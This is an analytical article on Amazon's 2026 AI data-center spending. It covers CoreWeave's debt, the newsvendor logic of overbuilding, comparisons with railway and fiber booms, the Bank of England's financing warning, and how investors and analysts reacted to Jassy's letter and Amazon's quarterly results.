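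CoreWeave had $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September, according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. Its third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier, and its backlog was $132.5 billion. But its interest expense for the quarter was $846 million, four times its operating income, and it lost $709 million. Finance chief Nitin Agrawal said the parent company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields.

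Its borrowing costs had risen sharply since the spring:

| | Backed by customer contracts | Unsecured |
|---|---|---|
| March and April 2026 | About 5.9% | 9.75% |
| November 2026 | 7% to 7.5%, expected on a planned loan | About 14% to 15% |

The last figure is an estimate, based on Dina's report that the planned loan would cost about half the yield on CoreWeave's junk bonds. CoreWeave's shares had also fallen by more than 40% in October. The trend.at article *US-Cloud-Anbieter CoreWeave übertrifft Erwartungen* (2026) reports that the company became a focus of fears about an AI bubble that month.

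CoreWeave is now raising money from its customers. It received $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). It expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Customers who pay that far ahead must want the capacity badly, but they also take on some of the risk that CoreWeave won't deliver it.

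### Two readings of the deal

The Meta deal can be read as supporting Jassy, because it is good evidence of a shortage of computing capacity. Meta was planning to spend well over $100 billion in 2026, mostly on its own data centers, and still had to rent capacity from someone else. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August that its near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*).

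Meta's CoreWeave deal is weaker evidence that the spending will pay off. Meta wants the capacity to develop and run its own AI, and Singh describes the company as rushing to catch up with rivals after an underwhelming model release. The order shows that Meta's managers expect to need the computing, but not that users or advertisers will pay enough to cover the cost.

The other reading is that Meta is moving risk to a supplier with a lot of debt. Meta gets the machines without buying them, and CoreWeave will have to find another use for them when the contract ends. But Meta has promised to pay through 2032, by which time most of the chips will be near the end of a five- or six-year life. Construction delays are a larger risk for CoreWeave. If a site is late, Meta doesn't have to pay for it, but CoreWeave still owes interest on the loan.

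The Meta contract is probably one of the safer parts of CoreWeave's business. The greater danger comes from its unsecured debt and from loans that outlast the contracts behind them. CoreWeave was sold out and still could not cover its interest from operating income, so strong demand does not guarantee a profit. Amazon can cover its own interest many times over, largely because of businesses that predate the AI boom.

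### The argument for building extra

Jassy gives another answer to worries about overbuilding in a later passage on company culture, separate from his defense of AI spending. He writes that a company pursuing a big opportunity may end up investing "a little more than needed", which he thinks is better than missing much of the benefit by "cutting it too fine".

Operations researchers call this type of decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose that missing a unit of capacity costs three times as much as having one idle. If *p* is the probability that the next unit will be idle, building it has an expected cost of 1 × *p*, and not building it has an expected cost of 3 × (1 − *p*). The company should keep adding units until the two are equal:

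*p* = 3 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 3/4

It should therefore build enough to meet demand in 75% of possible outcomes. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20 gigawatts, it should build 17.5 gigawatts, although average demand is only 15. On average, 2.8 gigawatts would stand idle. If demand turned out to be 10 gigawatts, 7.5 would be idle, which is more than "a little". At the earlier estimate of $25 billion per gigawatt, that idle capacity would have cost about $190 billion.

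The three-to-one ratio is only an assumption, since Jassy gives no numbers. His break-even figure from July allows a rough check. It implies that $100 of servers brings in about $172.50 over five years, for a profit of $72.50 before interest and tax. That profit is what Amazon loses by not having the servers. What it loses by having too many depends on how much the surplus servers still earn:

| Surplus servers earn, as a share of the expected amount | Loss on each $100 | Cost of missing capacity ÷ cost of surplus | Build for |
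|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 0.7 | 42% of outcomes |
| 20% | $65.50 | 1.1 | 53% of outcomes |
| 44% | $24 | 3 | 75% of outcomes |

If surplus servers earned nothing, Amazon should build less than the midpoint of expected demand. The calculation leaves out other business AWS might lose by turning a customer away, which would strengthen Jassy's case. His argument is also stronger for buildings and power connections, which can serve later demand, than for chips, which lose value even when idle.

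### When every rival builds extra

A surplus server is more likely to earn 44% of the expected amount if only Amazon has overbuilt. If its rivals have too, Amazon and its rivals will all try to rent out spare machines at once. Each would accept almost any price above running costs, and Amazon would also earn less on its other machines as their contracts came up for renewal.

Suppose total demand in 2028 is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80 gigawatts, and four suppliers each expect a quarter of it. At three to one, each builds 17.5 gigawatts, for a total of 70, which is what a single supplier would build. But if each expects to win 30% of the market, each builds 21 gigawatts, for a total of 84. That is more than customers would need even in the best case. Each company has followed a sensible rule, but their expected shares add up to 120% of the market.

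Companies in other industries have made this kind of mistake. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), the economists Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson studied owners of ships that carry dry goods such as coal and grain. When earnings were high, owners ordered many new ships, and returns in the following years were poor. They argue that this happened because owners expected high earnings to last and gave too little thought to how many ships their competitors were ordering.

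Even a company that sees the problem may not be able to avoid it. If Amazon held back and its rivals didn't, Amazon would face the same low prices and also lose customers.

The best reply to bubble worries for now is that the hyperscalers can't build as much as they would like. Power, memory and finished buildings are scarce, and customers are waiting for most of what gets built. These limits make a glut less likely in the near term but do less to prevent one in 2028 or 2029, when many delayed projects could open together.

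### How spending plans grew during 2026

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked the four companies' plans for the year:

| Planned 2026 capex, $ billions | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | Over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

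The total rose by about $80 billion or more, but that overstates how much extra capacity the companies decided to build. Amazon attributed its $20 billion increase to memory prices, and up to $30 billion of the rise comes from replacing an estimate for Microsoft with a higher figure. Microsoft made its October cut because other companies delivered capacity late, not because demand weakened.

Actual spending grew faster than the plans. It passed $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier and equal to 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, similarly puts the 2026 total at nearly three times the 2024 level. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives a total of up to $828 billion for five companies.

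### Railways and optical fiber

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s was larger relative to the economy than the four hyperscalers' spending plans for 2026. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied both the railway and internet booms, estimates that railway investment peaked at around 7% of Britain's yearly output in 1847. The hyperscalers' plans equal a little over 2% of US output, and some of that money will go to other countries.

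Parliament approved more than 9,000 miles of new line between 1844 and 1847, and companies never built about a third of it. Railway shares fell by about two thirds between 1845 and 1850. Even so, Britain's network roughly tripled in those years, from about 2,000 miles to 6,000. The railways were useful for generations, but many of their investors lost money.

The fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s is a closer comparison, because telecom companies were also building for a new kind of computing. Many of them relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the claimed rate but only about 8-fold at the rate Odlyzko found. Engineers also learned to send much more data through each fiber, which added to the surplus capacity. By one widely quoted estimate, less than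 3% of the installed fiber was in use in the early 2000s. WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, had over $100 billion in assets when it went bankrupt in 2002, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history.

The 3% figure exaggerates the waste, because digging the trench was the main expense and extra strands cost little. Still, AI data centers in 2026 were very different, because customers reserved capacity before it opened. Cloud companies can also see how much their customers use, so they need not rely on a rumor about traffic. Their weak point is that the AI labs' commitments depend on the labs' own sales forecasts.

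Many telecom companies had large debts and small profits, as CoreWeave does. Amazon and its main rivals, by contrast, had very profitable businesses before they began spending on AI, so a glut would be more likely to reduce their returns than to bankrupt them.

The AI boom is riskier than the railway and fiber booms in one respect, because most of the cost of an AI data center is equipment that lasts five or six years. A company that bought unused fiber cheaply in 2002 could still use it 20 years later, and railways also lasted for decades. If demand for AI arrives ten years late, the buildings and power connections will still be useful, but the original chips will probably be worthless.

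### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's main concern is how companies are paying for the boom. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, the Bank calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It thinks this makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds. Amazon's bond sales through September equal nearly a third of that $305 billion. The Bank expects AI businesses to need even more financing in 2027 and thinks their borrowing may be raising interest rates for everyone else.

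*Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the hyperscalers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have more than $4 trillion in debts and other commitments, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. Many of these commitments don't appear as debt in the companies' accounts. For example, a separate company might borrow to build a data center, while a hyperscaler promises to lease the building or cover part of any loss. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell who would bear the loss if AI revenue fell short.

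The strongest reply is that much of the $4 trillion is payment for buildings and equipment that the companies will use for many years, not a loss or a debt due at once. Most of the companies are also very profitable. The Bank of England itself says that AI investment has supported global growth and that the financial system has coped well so far. Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November, according to Dow Jones, and the effects on other markets were limited.

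That is a good answer to the fear that any fall in AI shares will cause a financial crisis. It is less reassuring about debt, because lenders lose money only if borrowers stop paying, and the November fall did not test whether companies could repay their loans after a long drop in AI revenue. In such a slump, the lenders of CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan would still have a claim on Meta's payments, but holders of CoreWeave's unsecured notes would depend on CoreWeave itself for repayment.

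## How investors and analysts reacted

Investors liked Jassy's letter. On April 9, 2026, Amazon's shares rose 5.6% to $233.65, their biggest one-day gain in over four months (Malik, 2026, *AMZN Stock Turns Positive For 2026 On AWS Momentum*). The gain of about $12.40 a share almost matched the loss on February 6, the day after Amazon announced its plan. It also took the shares slightly above their price on February 4, before the two-day fall began.

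### Estimating the letter's effect

Shares often rise because the whole market does. To correct for this, analysts use a method called an event study, which subtracts what a company's shares would probably have done without the news. The simplest version subtracts the market's move. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 0.62% that day, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as Middle East peace talks lift sentiment* (2026). Subtracting that leaves a gain of about 5 percentage points for Amazon.

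Amazon's shares had closed at about $221.26 the day before. At that price, its 10.73 billion shares were worth about $2.37 trillion, and 5% of that is about $118 billion.

A more careful estimate accounts for how much Amazon's shares usually move with the market. Lodes (2026), in *Amazon.com (AMZN)*, a report for the University of Iowa's student-run Henry Fund, puts Amazon's beta at 1.23, meaning that its shares tend to rise or fall by 1.23% when the market moves by 1%. Using this beta lowers the estimate only to about $115 billion, because the market moved so little.

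The choice of comparison makes a bigger difference:

| Compared with | Its move on April 9 | Amazon's extra gain, percentage points | Extra market value ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +0.6% | 5.0 | 118 |
| Nasdaq Composite | +0.8% | 4.8 | 113 |
| Chip shares | +2.1% | 3.5 | 83 |
| Software shares | −2.2% | 7.8 | 185 |

Chip shares are probably the best guide to how investors felt about AI that day, and comparing Amazon with them would make the letter's estimated effect smaller. But there was no general AI rally. Applied Digital, which operates data centers, fell 8% after reporting a larger loss. Retail shares rose 4.1%, but that isn't a useful comparison if the figure includes Amazon, whose own gain would account for much of the rise.

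The ceasefire in the Iran war, which lifted the whole market on April 8, makes it harder to tell how much of Amazon's gain on Thursday came from the letter. Malik reports that the shares gained over 13% in four days, so they must have risen about 7% in the three days before the letter came out on April 9. The S&P 500 rose about 3% in those three days, based on the figures in Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 4/9/2026* (2026). If investors were still buying Amazon because of the ceasefire, some of Thursday's gain would have happened without the letter.

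The letter also included news that had little to do with AI spending. SiliconANGLE reports that Jassy expected the Leo satellite service to start in mid-2026, planned 100 new Whole Foods stores and was considering selling Amazon's warehouse robots to other companies. Investors had been worried about the cost of the satellites, so the expected start date may have reassured them.

The letter probably added $80 billion to $120 billion to Amazon's market value. That is large compared with the $200 billion plan, but it measures only how much investors changed their minds in a day. They could have been too pessimistic before the letter or too optimistic after it.

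### What was new in the letter

Investors already knew about the $200 billion plan and OpenAI's $100 billion commitment, so neither should have moved the shares much. The new information was AWS's AI revenue run rate of over $15 billion, the run rate of over $20 billion for Amazon's chips, and the statement that customers had made commitments for a substantial portion of AWS's 2026 capex.

Reuters credits the AI figure for the rise in the shares. AWS's sales already included AI revenue. But Amazon was not due to report its first-quarter results for another three weeks, and a large, fast-growing AI business suggested that AWS's total sales for the quarter might beat forecasts, which they did.

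Malik says the chip run rate has doubled since the fourth-quarter results, but part of that increase probably came from adding Nitro to the total.

The statement on commitments may have mattered most to investors who had sold in February, because it directly addressed the fear that Amazon was building for customers who might never come. But it was the vaguest of the three. All of this information came out at once, so the share price cannot show how much each part contributed.

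### What analysts said

The investment firm William Blair praised the letter most strongly. Malik reports that the firm called it Jassy's "most impactful" so far, with the clearest defense of Amazon's direction and new evidence for it. The firm also added Amazon to its "Conviction list" of favorite shares. Its praise is fair as a comparison with Jassy's earlier letters, since he had never given shareholders so many figures on AI, but is less convincing as a judgment of the investment, because none of the new figures was a return on capital.

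On April 10, 64 of the 68 analysts who covered Amazon already rated its shares a "buy" or better, and the other four rated them a "hold". Their average 12-month target price was $281.27, about 20% above the market price.

Such a consensus is weak evidence for the spending plan. Analysts recommend buying far more often than selling, and some work for banks that earn fees for selling Amazon's bonds. A "buy" rating also covers the whole company at its current price, so an analyst could dislike the plan and still think the shares had fallen too far.

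The changes in analysts' targets are more informative. Sherwood News' *Analysts think Amazon’s sky-high capex is a good thing* collects notes from February 6, two months before the letter. All of the analysts quoted were positive about the shares, but most cut their targets:

| Analyst | Old target | New target | Cut | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doug Anmuth, JPMorgan | $305 | $265 | 13% | Lower profit in the near term |
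| Dan Ives, Wedbush | $340 | $300 | 12% | Investors need to see returns |
| Brian Nowak, Morgan Stanley | $315 | $300 | 5% | Unclear return on satellites |
| Deutsche Bank | $300 | $290 | 3% | None given about AWS |

Ives wrote that Amazon was in "prove-it mode". He thought the spending fitted Amazon's long-term strategy but would weigh on the shares until investors saw more tangible returns. The letter gave evidence of revenue but not of profit, so it only partly met this demand. AWS's higher margins later in the year were better evidence of returns.

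Dan Romanoff of Morningstar was also cautious. He thought demand for AWS was strong but that higher capex would limit how much Amazon's margins could grow in the near term. He left his valuation unchanged and called the shares attractive after their fall. His concern about margins was reasonable, but Amazon's operating margin has since risen to a record of nearly 14% in the third quarter, according to 鲍. Much of the equipment Amazon bought in 2026 had not yet begun to depreciate, so the pressure Romanoff expected may still come.

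Anmuth acknowledged that $200 billion had some "shock value", but pointed out that it was only about 30% above annualized spending in the last quarter of 2025. He estimated that about $45 billion was for retail, which would leave up to $155 billion for AWS, compared with $136 billion if AWS's share had stayed at its 2025 level.

Deutsche Bank defended the plan most strongly. Its analysts argued that Amazon was bringing forward cloud spending it would have made over many years anyway, and that AWS already earned a "very healthy" return on invested capital. If the first argument is right, spending should eventually fall below the level it would otherwise have reached. Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027, so there is no sign of this yet. The second argument, like Jassy's, relies on AWS's past performance.

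Dave Wagner, the portfolio manager, was more critical than any of these analysts. He objected in February, when AWS was growing by 24%, that Amazon was spending too much for the growth it was getting. His objection is weaker now that growth has reached 39%, although Amazon's spending has risen even faster.

### How the valuation method changes the verdict

Lodes's May 1 report valued Amazon at $169.61 a share using one method and $305.98 using another. The shares were trading at $265.06, so the first value was 36% below the market price and the second was 15% above it.

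The lower value comes from a discounted cash flow calculation. Lodes forecasts Amazon's free cash flow for each year and divides it by 1.0975 once for every year investors have to wait. At that rate, $100 received in ten years is worth about $39 today. Since Amazon pays for servers before they bring in revenue, heavy spending lowers the value unless the later revenue is large enough to make up for the cost and the delay.

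In this forecast, free cash flow stays negative through 2028, and about five sixths of the value of Amazon's operations comes from 2035 onward, so the result is very sensitive to guesses about the distant future. The $169.61 figure assumes that profit will eventually grow by 2.5% a year, while the tables at the end of the same report assume 4% and, with almost the same discount rate, give $190.04.

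The higher value comes from a sum of the parts. Lodes values the stores, advertising and AWS separately, using multiples of the sales and operating income he expects in 2027. For AWS, the calculation looks like this:

- Sales of $201 billion × 15 = $3,017 billion
- Operating income of $66.4 billion × 22 = $1,460 billion
- Average of the two = $2,239 billion

The two results for AWS are far apart, and averaging them hides how uncertain the valuation is. Lodes would have valued Amazon at about $405 a share using only the sales multiples for all three businesses, and at about $207, well below the market price, using only the operating income multiples.

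A multiple of sales is also a poor way to judge this plan, because it leaves out what the sales cost. It gives AWS the same value whether Amazon spends $100 billion or $200 billion to reach $201 billion in sales. A multiple of operating income is better because it reflects depreciation, but it still leaves out equipment that Amazon has bought and not yet switched on. Of these methods, only discounted cash flow counts all the capital spending.

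Lodes recommends buying the shares, with a target of $295 in the conclusion. In that target, the cash flow value has a weight of only about 8%, and the sum of the parts makes up the rest. Equal weights would give about $238, which would suggest that the shares were too expensive. The sum of the parts needs a weight of at least 70% to justify the market price. A third estimate, based on the share prices of similar companies relative to their profit, is $222.56, which is also below the market price.

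This is a student's report, and Amazon's results have already put many of its assumptions out of date. Lodes expected AWS to grow by 25% in 2026 with an operating margin of 32%, and AWS has done much better on both. But his capex assumptions of $200 billion for 2026 and $215 billion for 2027 now look too low. He also expected Amazon to need only about $40 billion of net new debt over the decade, and it sold more than twice that amount of bonds in 2026 alone. An updated cash flow valuation could be higher or lower, depending on whether the extra profit outweighs the extra spending.

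### Three sets of results

Amazon has reported quarterly results three times since the letter, and AWS grew faster each time. The shares did not always rise:

| Results | AWS growth | Amazon's spending plans | First reaction, after hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 29 | 28% | About $200 billion in 2026 | −2%, then +3% |
| July 30 | 37% | Raised to about $220 billion | More than +9% |
| October 29 | 39% | Unchanged for 2026, significantly more in 2027 | About −7% |

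Amazon's April results beat almost all forecasts. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon’s cloud sales are growing the most in 15 quarters*, reports that AWS's sales were $37.58 billion, compared with the $36.6 billion that analysts expected. Amazon also forecast total second-quarter sales of $194 billion to $199 billion, above analysts' forecast of $188.96 billion. The shares slipped by nearly 2% and then rose about 3%. Fortune's headline on the story mentions only the initial drop, which it attributes to investors' reaction to AI spending.

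That was a small gain for such good results, probably because investors had already heard much of the good news. In the nine days before the results, Amazon had announced Anthropic's $100 billion commitment, a Graviton deal with Meta and a larger partnership with OpenAI. The share price in Lodes's report is 13% above the close on the day of the letter. Analysts had raised their expectations too. The average price target in the report is $302.39, about $21 higher than three weeks earlier, although the two averages may not cover the same analysts.

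The share price reaction in July is the best evidence that investors would accept higher spending. Amazon added $20 billion to its capex plan and reported negative free cash flow, yet its shares rose more than 9% after hours. The difference was profit. In February, Amazon had announced higher spending along with a profit forecast that disappointed investors. Gerut reports that in the July results, operating income rose to $27.5 billion from $19.2 billion a year earlier, with AWS supplying $6.4 billion of the increase. AWS's margin was also far above analysts' forecasts.

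Amazon's stock fell in October even though AWS was growing at its fastest pace in nearly five years and Jassy had just forecast growth of more than 40% for each of the next two years. Share prices respond to the difference between results and expectations, and AWS's sales beat forecasts by only 1.3% in October, compared with 2.7% in April. MarketWatch's *Amazon's stock drops* (2026) calls the AWS results "modest" and also cites weak growth in advertising.

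The rest of Amazon's results were slightly disappointing:

- Earnings were $1.89 a share, 4% below the $1.97 that analysts expected.
- Total sales were $201.9 billion, just short of the expected $202.2 billion.
- The middle of Amazon's sales forecast for the fourth quarter was $243.5 billion, against analysts' $244.2 billion.

The two sales shortfalls were tiny, but D'Innocenzio reports that investors also worried about how much cash Amazon was using. In July, the bad news about cash had come with a big improvement in profit, but in October there was no comparable surprise to offset it.

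The earnings miss is a poor guide to how Amazon's business was doing. Earnings per share fell 3% from a year earlier, but sales grew and the operating margin reached a record, so operating income must have risen. The decline therefore came from items outside Amazon's main operations, such as investment gains, interest or tax.

### The fall that mostly disappeared

The drop of about 7% on October 29 was in after-hours trading, when few people trade and prices can move a long way. By the close the next day, Amazon was down 1.4%, less than the wider market. The Nasdaq fell 2.9% and the S&P 500 fell 1.8% in its worst day since June, according to Associated Press' *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tumble amid Big Tech earnings misses, AI spending fears* (2026) reports that technology shares in the S&P 500 fell 4.2%.

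Measured the same way as for April 9, investors' reaction to the October results was, surprisingly, slightly positive. Subtracting the S&P 500's move leaves Amazon with a gain of 0.4 percentage points, and subtracting the Nasdaq's leaves a gain of about 1.5 points.

The measure is less reliable than it was in April. Xinhua attributes the sell-off partly to Amazon's and Alphabet's results. If Amazon's report helped push the whole market down, subtracting the market's fall removes some of the effect being measured. Other bad news also played a large part. Intel lost 28.6% after a weak forecast, and Alphabet had fallen by more than 12% the day before. The safest conclusion is that investors were worried about AI spending in general and did not single out Amazon.

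Joe Tigay, a portfolio manager at Equity Armor Investments, told clients that the AI trade was leaving its "hopes and dreams phase" and entering the "show me" phase. Ives had said much the same about Amazon in February. Jassy's forecasts helped Amazon's shares in April, but an even bolder forecast in October did not lift them.

### The latest ratings and share price

Analysts have barely changed their overall view. In late November, Amazon had 59 "buy" ratings and no "sell" ratings (Jadeja, 2026, *Amazon Has 59 Buy Ratings and Not a Single Sell*), while two analysts rated the shares a "hold" (Jadeja, 2026, *Amazon Is Bouncing on Black Friday After a Rough Week*).

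The second article also sets a target of $317.06, which deserves little weight. Its published calculation adjusts a base price of $208 by +2%, −1% and +3%, which comes to about $216. It also reports free cash flow of about $1 billion, when the correct figure was −$42.4 billion.

Jadeja also makes the more common argument that Amazon's shares are cheap, at about 20 times the past year's earnings compared with 27 times for Microsoft. But those earnings include the huge one-time gain in the second quarter, which came mostly from a rise in the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Excluding that quarter's non-operating income, after tax at 21%, raises Amazon's ratio to almost 30, above Microsoft's.

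The share price has been much less steady than the ratings. It was about $272 on November 4. The next morning, amid heavy selling across the market, it was down 5.5%, a loss of about $155 billion in market value, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Amazon Drops 5.5%, Erasing Around $155 Billion in One Session* (2026). That fall was larger than the whole estimated effect of the letter. The price had dropped to $244.43 by November 25, then recovered to about $262 on December 1, judging by the terms of the convertible notes that Amazon sold that week.

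At $262, the shares were 12% above their April 9 close. Most of that gain could reflect the broader market, since the S&P 500 rose 11% between April 9 and October 30.

The December price already seems to include much of the growth Jassy has forecast, so shareholders who bought then might gain little even if he is right about AWS's growth in 2027. If AWS's sales reach $246 billion that year and its margin stays at 38.7%, its operating income will be about $95 billion. Putting that into Lodes's calculation, with his other figures and only the operating income multiples, gives about $267 a share. The estimate is rough because it leaves out Amazon's new debt and most of the value of its stake in Anthropic.
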